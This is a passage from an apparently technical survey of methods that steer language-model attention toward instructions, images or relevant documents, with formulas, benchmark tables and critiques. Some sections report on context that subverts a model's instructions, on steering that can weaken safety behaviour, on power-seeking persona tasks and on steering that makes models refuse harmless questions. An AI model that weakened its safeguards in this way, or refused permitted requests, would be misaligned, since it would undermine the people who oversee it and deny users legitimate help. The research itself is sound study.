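$$a'_{it} = a_{it}\left(1 + \frac{(1-\beta)\sum_{s \in S} a_{is}}{\sum_{r \in R} a_{ir}}\right)$$

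The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would take attention away from the ordinary tokens, but the paper's text describes this version. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.50, the later sinks 0.30 and the ordinary tokens 0.20. The correction lowers the later sinks to 0.12 and raises the ordinary tokens to 0.38, almost double.

When Yu and colleagues edited one head at a time, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose in about three quarters of cases. Because not every edit helps, ACT selects heads by testing each one on 1,000 labelled examples per dataset.

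Llama-30B's average over seven multiple-choice datasets rose from 61.89% to 69.19%, but this was by far the largest gain. Llama2-7B-chat rose from 62.08% to 63.80%, and four models gained only 0.32 to 1.09 points on MMLU. The unedited Llama-30B had also done surprisingly badly on some of the datasets. On PIQA, where each question has two options, it scored 55.44%, while the much smaller Llama2-7B-chat scored 63.22%. Part of Llama-30B's gain may come from fixing a problem with the prompt format.

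Yu and colleagues also tried other ways of moving attention on MMLU. Llama2-7B-chat scored 46.50% unedited, 46.82% with ACT and 46.21% when they moved attention towards the sinks instead. One would expect this order if later sinks do harm, though the differences are very small. Extra attention to text that looks important can evidently give worse results than no edit, since the score fell to 46.10% when all the freed attention went to the question and to 45.24% when it went to the answer options.

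### Changing only the first token's share

Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, edit nothing but the first token. They multiply its weight $a_0$ by a factor γ and renormalise:

$$a'_0 = \frac{\gamma a_0}{1 + (\gamma - 1)a_0}, \qquad a'_j = \frac{a_j}{1 + (\gamma - 1)a_0} \quad (j \geq 1)$$

This is the same as adding $\log \gamma$ to the first token's score. Han and colleagues say that a γ above 1 flattens the rest of the pattern and a γ below 1 sharpens it. That is true of the absolute differences between the other tokens' weights, but the ratios between those weights stay the same.

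If the first token's value is close to zero, the edit mainly scales the head's output up or down. For example, if $a_0$ is 0.8, setting γ = 0.6 raises the other tokens' total weight from 0.20 to 0.29, and the head's output grows by nearly half. Setting γ = 1.5 lowers their total weight to 0.14.

Whether more or less attention to the first token helps depends on the task. More attention improved sentiment judgments of film reviews, while less improved answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage. Heads also differ, so Han and colleagues use labelled examples to choose both the heads and γ. A second version, which needs no labels, picks the setting that makes the model's predictions most confident. Its results were close to those of the first.

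The table gives average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent.

| Method | Seven classification datasets | Seven multiple-choice datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 59.7 | 58.8 |
| ACT | 60.1 | 59.2 |
| AutoPASTA | 63.7 | 60.2 |
| ZeroTuning | 71.4 | 61.5 |

ZeroTuning did best on average, and it doesn't require identifying which text is important. But its large gain in classification calls for some caution. On a dataset for classifying sentences as subjective or objective, accuracy rose from 44.6% to 66.6%. Guessing would get about 50%, so the unedited model can't have been doing the task properly. Han and colleagues found that the method corrects the model's uncertain answers but not its confident mistakes.

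The main version of ZeroTuning learns from labelled data, so it can be compared with ordinary fine-tuning. With the same 500 labelled examples, ZeroTuning raised accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 69.6% to 82.4%, and light fine-tuning raised it to 81.2%. Using both raised it to 83.6%.

### Giving image tokens more weight

Models that read images sometimes describe objects that aren't there. Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, found that such a model often repeated the same invented object when they removed the picture and left only the text it had already written. They also found that LLaVA gave its 576 image tokens relatively little attention.

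Their method, PAI, raises the score of every image token $j$ as the model predicts the next word:

$$s'_{nj} = s_{nj} + \alpha\,|s_{nj}|$$

Here $n$ is the last position. PAI edits every head, starting only at the layers where the first-token sink has formed, on the theory that a sink indicates spare attention. It also compares the prediction with one made without the image, much as Prompt Highlighter compares two versions of a prompt.

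Liu and colleagues describe the edit as amplifying the model's original attention, with less change where attention is low. The formula does this only for positive scores. With α = 0.5, a score of 4 rises by 2, a score of 0 stays the same, and a score of −4 also rises by 2. A patch with a strongly negative score, which got little attention from the head, can therefore gain more than a patch with a score near 0.

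They tested the strength of the edit on 500 pictures with LLaVA-1.5. The F1 score in the table falls when a description includes objects that aren't in the picture or omits objects that are.

| α | Descriptions with an invented object (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 46.2 | 75.9 |
| 0.2 | 47.4 | 76.9 |
| 0.4 | 42.4 | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 74.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 62.6 |

At α = 0.5, invented objects became much rarer, with little harm to the descriptions. At 0.6 they nearly disappeared, but the descriptions lost a lot of correct content, and at 0.7 the output was so poor that Liu and colleagues stopped the test. The useful range is narrow and differs between models. The F1 score of MiniGPT-4, which has only 32 image tokens, had already fallen from 69.4 to 61.5 at α = 0.5.

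All the rows with the attention edit also include the comparison with the missing image. The rate of invented objects didn't fall at α = 0.2, so most of the later improvement probably came from the attention edit.

*Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) reports that models invent objects when they attend too much to either the text or the image, so increasing attention to the image doesn't always help.

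### Subtracting the effect of position

Models' weakness with long inputs is named after *Lost in the Middle* (2023). In the paper's main test, a model answers a question from a set of documents, only one of which contains the answer. Models did best when that document came near the beginning or end of the input and worse when it was in the middle.

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, repeated the test with a long-context version of Vicuna-7B and 20 documents. The model's attention followed the same curve as its accuracy, even after they shuffled the documents, so position itself affected attention. In 74% of the wrong answers the model gave when the right document was in the middle, the document closest in wording to the answer was among the half that received more attention.

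That is only a correlation, so they tried to remove the bias. They assumed that the attention to document $d$ at position $k$ is a sum of two effects plus noise:

$$\text{Attn}(d, k) = \text{rel}(d) + \text{bias}(k) + \varepsilon$$

To measure the bias, they put the same dummy document at each position in turn. Subtracting its attention from that of a real document at the same position cancels the bias term:

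$$\text{Attn}(d, k) - \text{Attn}(\text{dummy}, k) \approx \text{rel}(d) - \text{rel}(\text{dummy})$$

The last term is the same for every document, so the differences rank the documents by relevance. When the right document was in the middle, Vicuna's raw attention ranked it among the top three in 20.5% of cases, barely better than the 15% expected by chance. The calibrated attention did so in 68.3%. The model had evidently picked out relevant documents, but the effect of position hid this.

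Hsieh and colleagues then used the calibrated values to edit attention. A softmax turns the values into a target for each document, and all the weights within a document are multiplied by the same factor. The total attention on the documents stays the same. The researchers edited only the last 16 of the model's 32 layers, because editing earlier layers could make the output unstable.

The table gives the percent accuracy before and after calibration with 20 documents. SynthWiki consists of articles about invented people, so a model can't know the answers from its training. Tulu-2-7B is another chat model.

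| Dataset and model | Answer in first document | Tenth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Vicuna-7B | 71.93 → 66.40 | 47.34 → 56.19 | 50.65 → 51.75 |
| Natural Questions, Tulu-2-7B | 56.94 → 57.17 | 35.32 → 43.08 | 46.59 → 61.50 |
| SynthWiki, Vicuna-7B | 53.73 → 57.77 | 43.63 → 51.21 | 60.20 → 68.78 |
| SynthWiki, Tulu-2-7B | 80.40 → 82.22 | 60.30 → 75.15 | 95.75 → 96.14 |

Calibration helped in the middle every time, which is good evidence that positional bias in attention causes part of the weakness. It doesn't seem to cause all of it, because Tulu-2-7B still did 21 points worse in the middle than at the end on SynthWiki, though an inaccurate estimate of the bias could also explain some of that gap. In the first row, most of the gain in the middle was offset by a loss at the first position, and the average over the three positions rose by only 1.5 points.

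The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needs an extra run of the model for every document position. Reordering the documents is an alternative that doesn't change how attention is computed. Attention sorting, which repeatedly reorders them by the attention they receive, averaged 62.89% for Vicuna on Natural Questions, compared with 58.11% for calibration. For Tulu on the same questions, attention sorting scored 44.57%, compared with 53.91% for calibration. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reports that a single round of sorting isn't enough even when the bias is corrected.

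### How much is left to correct

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) presents a theory in which the weakness is inevitable in deep models that read from left to right. On this theory, the middle has less influence on the output even before training. In Qwen2-0.5B, the disadvantage grew over the first 100 training steps. But 100 steps are a tiny part of a model's training, and the paper leaves open whether special training could close the gap. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) had already reported largely closing it in Mistral-7B by training the model on questions whose answers might be anywhere in a long text.

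Recent models do much better on the original kind of test. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the right document at five positions among 20. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Vicuna's gap in Hsieh and colleagues' test was 24.6, although the questions were different. With 500 questions per language, a two-point gap could easily arise by chance, especially between the highest and lowest of five scores. The gap was sometimes larger in other languages, for example 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Li and colleagues ran these tests without extended reasoning, and they report that models that reason at length before answering show almost no position bias.

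Longer inputs can produce a different curve. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally favored the most recent text and often did better with information in the middle than at the start. The curve also varied by task in *MGAL* (2026), where accuracy was lowest in the middle for questions about words and paragraphs. When the models had to fill in a missing sentence, most did best in the middle, apparently because they relied on superficial cues. A correction fitted to one model and task could therefore reduce accuracy on another model or task.

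The strongest evidence that models still use the middle of long inputs poorly comes from *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), which places school mathematics problems within other text. With the problem in the middle of only 8,000 tokens, a Qwen model solved 4% of the problems, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi k2.5 40%. Repeating the problem in the middle raised Kimi k2.5 to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash to 70%, but didn't help Qwen. The models could solve the problems when a copy was at the end, so they didn't lack the ability.

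These failures may not come from attention bias alone. In part of the study, the surrounding text included solutions, so a model might not recognise which problem to solve. Hsieh and colleagues' calibration might not help either, because it ranks documents by their relevance to a question that the model has already identified. Anyone who can edit the prompt can more simply repeat the task at the end.

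## Raising attention to instructions in every head

A chatbot often receives its most important instructions only once, in a system prompt that the developer puts before the conversation. As the conversation gets longer, more text competes with that prompt for attention. GUIDE, SpotLight and InstABoost add a bias to the instruction's attention scores in every head, so they don't need PASTA's search for suitable heads. GUIDE and InstABoost add the same bias everywhere, while SpotLight adjusts the bias according to how much attention the instruction already gets.

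### Why instructions fade

If a head spread its attention evenly over $t$ tokens, an instruction of $K$ tokens would have an attention mass of $K/t$. For a 50-token instruction, that is 0.10 in a text of 500 tokens and 0.01 in a text of 5,000. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) derives this decline and concludes that instructions fade because the text gets longer, regardless of the pattern of the dialogue. Real heads attend unevenly, but each new token still adds a positive term to the softmax denominator.

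*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) had already suggested that language models drift from their system prompts during a dialogue because their attention to those prompts falls. In its test, two models, each with its own system prompt, drifted from their prompts as they talked to each other. The paper also introduces split-softmax, which raises attention to the system prompt without training. This method balanced obedience and general performance better than two baselines.

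An experiment in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* supports the same explanation, but the paper warns that attention weights don't reliably show how information flows. Attention sinks receive weight but carry no information specific to the prompt, and the vectors of later tokens may still contain information from an instruction that gets little direct attention.

Adding a fixed bias $b$ makes the instruction count as if it had $e^b K$ tokens. With even attention otherwise, its mass becomes

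$$m' = \frac{K e^b}{K e^b + t - K}$$

With $e^b = 4$, the 50-token instruction has an attention mass of 0.31 in a text of 500 tokens and 0.04 in a text of 5,000. The mass still falls as the text grows, but it takes four times as much other text to reduce it to a given level as it would without the bias.

### GUIDE: a fixed bias on tagged text

Silva, de Domenico and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Attention to What Matters*, let users put tags around the important part of a prompt. If $G$ is the set of tagged tokens, their method, GUIDE, changes the scores to

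$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \Delta \quad \text{for } j \in G$$

The recommended Δ is about 2 for instructions, which multiplies the odds by 7.4, and 1 for a piece of information, which multiplies them by 2.7.

The main test of GUIDE had Mistral-7B Instruct summarise English web pages, with "Summarize in French" before the text. The share of summaries in French rose from 29.4% to 60.4% with Δ = 2. Writing the instruction in capitals or adding "Important:" made no notable difference. Fine-tuning did worse than GUIDE until it had used about a million tokens of training text.

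With a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, capitals sometimes do nearly as well. The table gives the scores in percent. The second task was to find a sentence hidden in a long text, and the third was to follow a JSON template.

| Task | Unedited | Capitals | GUIDE, best Δ tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary in French | 43.4 | 40.8 | 59.8 |
| Hidden sentence | 65.2 | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| JSON template | 14.4 | 21.1 | 24.1 |

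In the French task, the instruction came before the whole text, where it can easily lose its effect on the output. Silva and colleagues didn't report a test with the instruction after the text. That comparison would have been useful because moving an instruction takes no extra work and had made a large difference to GPT-J's results in the PASTA experiments.

### Using capitals to set the bias

The best Δ varies by model and task, so Silva and colleagues also offer a way to estimate it without labelled examples. They define a measure called Influence, which follows the instruction's content through the layers. It starts at 1 for the instruction's tokens and 0 for all others. If $E$ is a token's vector before an attention layer and $U$ is what the layer adds to it, the new Influence is

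$$I_{\text{new}} = \frac{\lVert E \rVert \, I(E) + \lVert U \rVert \, I(U)}{\lVert E \rVert + \lVert U \rVert}$$

Here $I(U)$ is approximately the average Influence of the tokens the layer read from, weighted by attention. The lengths matter because $E$ is typically about 100 times as long as $U$. A token that starts with an Influence of 0 and puts 0.30 of its attention on the instruction therefore ends the layer with an Influence of about 0.003. An older measure, attention rollout, weights $E$ and $U$ equally, so it greatly overestimates how much the layer changed the token.

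To choose Δ, the user runs the prompt once with the instruction in ordinary letters and once in capitals, and takes the difference in log Influence. This is reasonable when the instruction receives little attention, because a bias of Δ then multiplies that attention by nearly $e^\Delta$. But capitals are an odd standard for the French task, where they made Gemma follow the instruction slightly less often. Silva and colleagues also found that GUIDE usually changes the output more than capitals do at a similar Influence, so Influence misses part of the effect.

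The AUC measures how well Influence predicts success. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher on a measure than a randomly chosen failure, so a useless measure has an AUC of 0.5. For French summaries, Influence had an AUC of 0.74 and raw attention had 0.58. For hidden sentences, the AUCs were 0.62 and 0.48, but for JSON they were 0.63 and 0.64.

### SpotLight: a minimum share

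Venkateswaran and Contractor, who developed SpotLight in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, wanted to change attention only where the instruction has too little of it. For each query, SpotLight computes the instruction's current mass $m$ and compares it with a target $\tau$. If $m$ is below the target, it adds this bias to the instruction's scores:

$$b = \log \frac{\tau}{m}$$

If $m$ already reaches the target, it adds nothing.

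Suppose that $m$ is 0.10 and the target is 0.30. SpotLight adds $\log 3$, about 1.10, which triples the instruction's exponentials. That would triple its mass too if the softmax total stayed the same, but the total grows. The new mass is

$$m' = \frac{\tau}{1 + \tau - m} = \frac{0.30}{1.20} = 0.25$$

To reach 0.30 exactly, the bias has to raise the odds from 0.10/0.90 to 0.30/0.70:

$$b = \log \frac{\tau(1-m)}{m(1-\tau)} = \log \frac{0.27}{0.07} \approx 1.35$$

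SpotLight's formula therefore falls a little short of its target. The new mass lies between $\tau/(1+\tau)$ and $\tau$, so with a target of 0.30 it is at least 0.23. With the target of 0.10 that Venkateswaran and Contractor used in their main experiments, the minimum is 0.09, so the shortfall hardly matters. The minimum doesn't depend on the text's length, because SpotLight's bias grows as the instruction's share shrinks.

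The table compares SpotLight at a target of 0.30 with a fixed bias of 1.35, which is the bias needed to raise a head's attention to the instructions from 0.10 to 0.30.

| Mass before | After the fixed bias | After SpotLight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A fixed bias works poorly on a head that already gives the instruction 0.90 of its attention. The bias can raise that share by only 0.07, but it cuts the attention left for everything else from 0.10 to 0.03. Any contribution from the user's question therefore shrinks by more than two thirds. SpotLight avoids this by leaving the head's attention unchanged.

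At the other end of the table, SpotLight changes attention much more than the fixed bias does. A head whose function is to attend to the previous word may give an instruction almost no attention. The fixed bias barely affects such a head, but SpotLight adds a bias of 5.7 and takes away nearly a quarter of the attention the head needs for the previous word.

### What SpotLight changed

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On average, the models followed every instruction in 43% of IFEval's 541 prompts without SpotLight and 51% with it, compared with 44% with PASTA. On a harder set with ten instructions per prompt, SpotLight raised the average from 17% to 23%. Every model improved on both tests.

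The unedited models scored only 35% to 49% on IFEval, whereas the model in Kang and Kim's comparison obeyed every instruction in 73.5% of prompts. The two studies used different models and different prompts. To make the instructions easy to mark, Venkateswaran and Contractor had another model rewrite each prompt with the task first and a list of instructions after it. This may have changed how hard the prompts were.

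They also built 300 conversations of five turns, with five instructions at the start. Over the five turns, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight. In a comparison of prompting strategies, repeating the instructions at every turn cut the unsteered drop from about 20% to about 5%. Repetition therefore limits the drop about as well as SpotLight does, though combining the two improved the results further.

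SpotLight raised exact matches on HotpotQA from an average of 50% to 55%. The researchers marked the two facts that contain the evidence for the answer, and an ordinary user who could do that would already have done much of the work of answering the question. On another benchmark, SpotLight helped most with the structure of the output and didn't make responses more helpful or supportive.

SpotLight was also tested on fewer heads. Steering a single head in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, or all the heads in one layer, often made the model worse than no steering. Steering one head position in every layer was better, and steering every head in every layer was best. In the PASTA experiment, by contrast, steering every head of LLaMA-7B did harm, probably because of the strength of the steering. PASTA adds the equivalent of a 4.6 bias even to heads that already attend to the instruction, while SpotLight's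 target of 0.10 leaves those heads unchanged.

In one ablation, they scaled the attention weights directly to reach the target, which did worse than adding a bias, especially at higher targets. They attribute this to disturbing the structure of the softmax. But multiplying a span's weights and renormalising is equivalent to adding a bias before the softmax, so where the edit is made can't explain the gap by itself. The direct version reaches 0.30 where SpotLight reaches 0.25, and it may also have lowered the instruction's mass in heads that were above the target. Kang and Kim describe a variant of this kind that always holds the mass at the target.

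### InstABoost and a theory of competing rules

InstABoost, from Guardieiro and colleagues, returns to a fixed bias. The instruction comes first in the prompt and occupies the first $K$ positions. In every layer and head, InstABoost changes the scores of those positions to

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + B, \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, K-1$$

and leaves all other scores alone.

This is almost the same edit as GUIDE's. The paper mainly adds an argument for why the edit should work and a broad comparison with other methods, both in a later revision.

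The argument uses Logicbreaks, an earlier framework that treats a language model as applying if–then rules. An instruction might supply the rule "if there is a question, answer sadly", and the rest of the prompt might supply "if the question is about the longest river, name the Nile". The model keeps a list of the facts established so far. At each step, it attends to the rules whose conditions hold and adds their conclusions to the list.

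Suppose that $m$ instruction rules and $k$ other rules apply at some step. (In this argument $m$ is a number of rules, not an attention mass.) The theory assumes that all applicable rules have the same score and that all others score much lower. After the boost, the attention weights are approximately

$$\frac{e^B}{m e^B + k} \;\text{ for each instruction rule}, \qquad \frac{1}{m e^B + k} \;\text{ for each other rule}$$

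Each rule adds this weight times a constant $\mu$ to the total for its conclusion. A conclusion counts as true once its total reaches 2/3.

Something in the context can break an instruction by making the model forget a fact or accept a false one. The boost weakens every rule in the context, so a disruptive one has to be stronger to succeed, by a factor of

$$\frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}$$

With two instruction rules, eight others and $e^B = 5$, the factor is 18/10, or 1.8. With 98 others, it is only 108/100, or 1.08. In the theory, $k$ grows by at least one at every step, because the model's own earlier states also compete for attention. A fixed bias therefore protects the instruction less as the output grows, which agrees with the simple calculation for even attention.

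The same equations predict that a strong boost does harm, because useful rules in the context also lose force. If $\mu$ is 7, a single context rule among the first ten has a force of 0.70, just enough to make its conclusion true. With $e^B = 5$, its force falls to 7/18, or 0.39, so the model would still answer sadly but would no longer name the Nile.

Guardieiro and colleagues prove that a boosted model still uses helpful context correctly, provided that $\mu$ is large enough for the chosen $B$. In a real model, training fixes the size of the values before anyone chooses $B$, so this condition may fail. The proof's other assumptions are also strong, since attention scores don't fall neatly into two levels, most instructions aren't sets of simple if–then rules, and a bias in one layer changes the input to the next.

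They tested the theory on a model trained on artificial logic problems. As $B$ increased, it took more repetitions of a disruptive text to make the model go wrong. On problems without such text, accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at $B = 2.5$. These results confirm the predictions for a model that actually applies rules of this kind. For chat models, the theory is more useful for predicting a trade-off than for calculating the right bias.

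It also doesn't explain why SpotLight should damage the context more than InstABoost does. The paper's theorem on this point is that a high enough target leaves too little attention for the context, but a target of 0.30 leaves the context at least 0.70 in every head that SpotLight changes. InstABoost with $e^B = 19$ raises attention on the instruction from 0.50 to 0.95, which leaves the context only 0.05. A likelier explanation is that SpotLight adds a large bias in heads that normally ignore the instruction. Applying SpotLight only to heads that already give the instruction some attention would test this.

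Another practical problem with InstABoost's formula is that it starts at position 0, and the first token is usually an attention sink. Suppose a head gives 0.60 of its attention to the sink, 0.05 to the instruction's words and 0.35 to the rest of the prompt. With $e^B = 4$, a boost that includes the sink raises the instruction's words only to 0.07 and lowers the rest of the prompt to 0.12. If the boost leaves the sink out, the instruction's words rise to 0.17 and the rest drops only to 0.30. If SpotLight counted the sink as part of the instruction, their combined attention of 0.65 would already exceed any usual target, so SpotLight would do nothing.

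### Comparison with prompting and activation steering

Guardieiro and colleagues compared these methods on 15 tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In six, the model had to answer questions while expressing an emotion such as anger or joy, and a classifier judged whether the emotion was present. In four, it had to answer as if it were seeking power or wealth. In others, it had to answer factual questions correctly or continue an offensive sentence respectfully. Two tasks concerned safety behaviour, which the same control can strengthen or weaken.

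The table gives average success in percent for the other 13 tasks. Another language model rated the fluency of the answers in the emotion tasks from 0 to 2, and the last column gives the average. The two activation steering methods obtain a vector from examples with and without the desired behaviour. DiffMean uses the difference between the average activations of the two sets of examples, and the linear method uses the parameters of a classifier that tells the two sets apart.

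| Method | Emotion | Power or wealth | Factual questions | Respectful text | Fluency (emotion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3 | 16.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 | 1.90 |
| Instruction only | 69.3 | 86.0 | 62.5 | 64.0 | 1.76 |
| DiffMean | 52.7 | 1.5 | 57.5 | 21.0 | 1.20 |
| Linear | 27.0 | 58.0 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 1.00 |
| PASTA | 82.3 | 88.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 1.81 |
| SpotLight | 92.7 | 79.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 1.42 |
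| InstABoost | 88.0 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 1.74 |

Writing the instruction accounts for most of the improvement. InstABoost added another 19 points for emotions and 6.5 for power and wealth, with almost no loss of fluency. It added nothing for factual questions, where the instruction was only to answer correctly. The paper says InstABoost never harms the results of prompting, but it scored two points lower than the instruction alone on respectful text. The margin of error is about nine points, so that difference could be chance.

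With SpotLight, the output expressed emotions most reliably but was less fluent. The average score for power and wealth was lower than with the instruction alone, mostly because SpotLight did worse on multiple-choice questions about power (54% against 72%).

Activation steering did poorly overall, but DiffMean made 90% of the answers joyful, more than any attention method. It made only 6% surprised. The comparison provides little evidence about combining the two approaches, because the activation methods appear to have used a vector in place of a written instruction, while the attention methods strengthened the written instruction.

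On a second model, Gemma-7b-it, InstABoost raised the average for emotions from 89% to 99% and for power and wealth from 46% to 60%. Scores on open questions about wealth rose from 38% to 84%, but scores on open questions about power stayed about the same, at 34% against 36%. PASTA reached 58% on the open questions about power.

### Choosing the strength

These results depend on how the researchers set each method's strength. They chose it using separate validation examples, trying values of $e^B$ from 1 to 20 for InstABoost and targets from 0.10 to 0.30 for SpotLight. For activation steering, they tried several middle layers and a range of strengths. In each case, they considered only settings with an average fluency of at least 1 on those examples and picked the one with the highest success.

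This procedure favours InstABoost over PASTA, whose scaling factor stayed at 0.01 throughout. PASTA also steered the heads that ranked in the top 700 for every task, and it might have done better with a stricter choice of heads. The selection rule is a problem for SpotLight because it ignored whether an answer addressed the question. A setting that produced sad but irrelevant sentences could be selected if they were reasonably fluent.

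A user with a new instruction would also need validation examples to choose $B$ this way. Venkateswaran and Contractor avoided such tuning by using the same target for every model and task, and they report that IFEval results stayed fairly stable when they varied it. But Kang and Kim found that a target of 0.30, which they took to be the recommended value, made performance much worse, and they chose 0.10 after a search on IFEval. They had written their own version of SpotLight because the official code wasn't public, so it isn't clear whether the model, the prompts or the code caused the disagreement, but 0.10 is the safer target to start with.

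The useful range of a fixed bias can end abruptly. Gemma-2-2B wrote 43.4% of its summaries in French without GUIDE, 51.4% with Δ = 0.5, 57.1% with Δ = 1 and 59.8% with Δ = 2, but only 0.2% with Δ = 5. A bias of 2 raises an attention mass of 0.10 to 0.45, while a bias of 5 raises it to 0.94. Silva and colleagues report no values between 2 and 5 for this task, so their results don't show where the collapse begins.

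### How over-steering shows

When the bias is far too strong, the output breaks down. Silva and colleagues asked Mistral to summarise in French a paragraph about Paris and set Δ to 9, which multiplies the instruction's odds by about 8,000. The model wrote in English and repeated the phrase "19th century" over and over.

Milder over-steering is easier to miss because the text still reads well. Llama-3-8B was asked to define art while expressing sadness. With a SpotLight target of 0.20, its answer included many sighs but still called art a reflection of human experience. With a target of 0.40, the printed answer is a single sentence about how sad the model feels, which takes much of its wording from the instruction and doesn't mention art. In another SpotLight example, the model was asked whether it would fabricate evidence against a corrupt politician and instructed to answer as if it were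 seeking power. It copied part of the instruction, replying, "I seek to stop the politician as if you were seeking power." Heads that copy words from earlier in the prompt may have been attending to the instruction when they should have been attending to the question.

InstABoost can have the same problem. In one printed example, Guardieiro and colleagues asked a model to name the world's longest river and to answer in a sad voice. With the instruction alone, the model named the Nile. With InstABoost, its answer was a lament about a river that carries the tears of the past, and the printed text breaks off without naming the river.

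An emotion classifier would score such an answer as a success, so Guardieiro and colleagues also had a language model rate relevance from 0 to 2. On the sadness task and on open questions about power, relevance fell steeply as they strengthened SpotLight but only gradually as they strengthened InstABoost. With strong activation steering, fluency collapsed instead. The relevance score counts any attempt to answer, even a wrong one, so it can miss a loss of accuracy. A task where the instruction adds nothing can reveal such a loss. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B answered 52% of the questions correctly with or without an instruction to be correct, but 46% with PASTA and 43% with SpotLight. Those drops are suggestive but within the margin of error.

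Silva and colleagues tested whether GUIDE lowers quality by comparing French summaries made with and without it to summaries by a much larger model. The GUIDE version was closer to the larger model's summary in 49% of pairs with Δ = 2 and 38.5% with Δ = 5. They compared only pairs in which both summaries were in French, which excludes outputs that failed completely.

When the instruction told a model what to refuse, Venkateswaran and Contractor also tested it on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kidnap" an audience's attention. With SpotLight's target set to 0.10, the models answered slightly more of these questions on average than they did unedited, but they answered fewer as the target rose. PASTA made two of the models refuse every harmless question. *The Safety Operator* (2026) argues that this is a limit of the whole approach. SpotLight can stop adding attention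 when an instruction has enough, but neither it nor InstABoost can reduce an instruction's effect below its ordinary level when the instruction itself is causing needless refusals.

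## Editing keys instead of attention weights

PASTA needs the full table of attention weights, which fast attention code such as FlashAttention never stores. SEKA avoids this by editing the keys of the marked tokens instead.

### Attention without a stored table

For a 4,362-token prompt, one head's attention pattern has about 19 million entries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that ordinary attention code spends most of its time moving such data between a GPU's large, slow memory and its small, fast memory. FlashAttention instead splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in the fast memory.

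For each query, FlashAttention keeps a running total of the exponentials of the scores and a running sum of the values, each multiplied by its exponential. It discards each block of scores after adding them in, and divides the sum by the total at the end. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the total goes from 7.39 to 10.11 to 11.11. The output is the same as with ordinary attention, but memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, and the code runs two to four times as fast.

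FlashAttention doesn't keep the attention weights, but it does keep the logarithm of each row's total, which *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* (2026) uses to estimate which blocks matter. A program could still reproduce PASTA's edit by adding an equivalent bias to the scores inside each block, provided the FlashAttention code accepts a bias.

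### Which biases fast code accepts

FlashAttention's own package, *flash-attn 2.8.3.post1*, has settings for a causal mask, a sliding window and ALiBi (a bias that grows more negative with distance). None of these can favour a span that the user marks. *FlashMask* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also describes FlashAttention's built-in mask support as limited.

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is more flexible because its standard attention function, *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, accepts a table of numbers to add to the scores. According to a reply in the forum thread *I wonder, what is SDPA backend support matrix for custom attn_mask?*, two of the fast implementations for NVIDIA GPUs can use such a table, but FlashAttention can't. The function doesn't allow this table together with its built-in causal mask, so the user has to put both the mask and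 the bias in the table, which then has an entry for every pair of tokens.

FlexAttention, another part of PyTorch, avoids the table. The user writes a short function that takes a score, the head and the positions of the two tokens, and returns a new score. PyTorch computes the bias while it computes attention, so a function for InstABoost's rule would only need to check whether a token is among the first $K$. The function also works during generation with stored keys.

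PyTorch's developers report in *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* that building these functions into the newest FlashAttention made FlexAttention 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast on workloads limited by computation. Colfax Research shows how to pass the functions to FlashAttention directly. But if a function hard-codes a number, such as the strength of the bias, PyTorch has to recompile the code for every new value. Looking up whether each token is marked can also slow the computation. PyTorch's documentation still labels FlexAttention a prototype.

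### How SEKA learns its directions

SEKA needs no change to the attention code. Its developers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write about 100 pairs of short contexts with a question about each. One context is "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds." The model being steered reads it in three prompts:

- The neutral prompt contains only the context.
- The positive prompt first asks what the portfolio manager allocates.
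- The negative prompt first asks what a climate model simulates.

The question comes first because these models read from left to right, so only an earlier question can affect the keys of the context. SEKA records each head's key for the answer, "capital", in all three prompts. Let $h_t$ be the key of answer token $t$ in the neutral prompt and $h_t^+$ its key in the positive one. For each head, SEKA computes

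$$\Omega^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t h_t (h_t^+)^\top$$

A singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into directions, each with a number for its strength. SEKA keeps the strongest directions until their strengths add up to a chosen share of the total, often more than 90%. If $U$ has these directions as its columns, then $P^+ = UU^\top$ extracts the part of a key that lies along them. The same steps with the negative prompts produce $P^-$, except that SEKA keeps the weakest directions. The edited key of a marked token is

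$$k'_j = k_j + \frac{g^+ P^+ k_j + g^- P^- k_j}{2}$$

where $g^+$ and $g^-$ set the strength.

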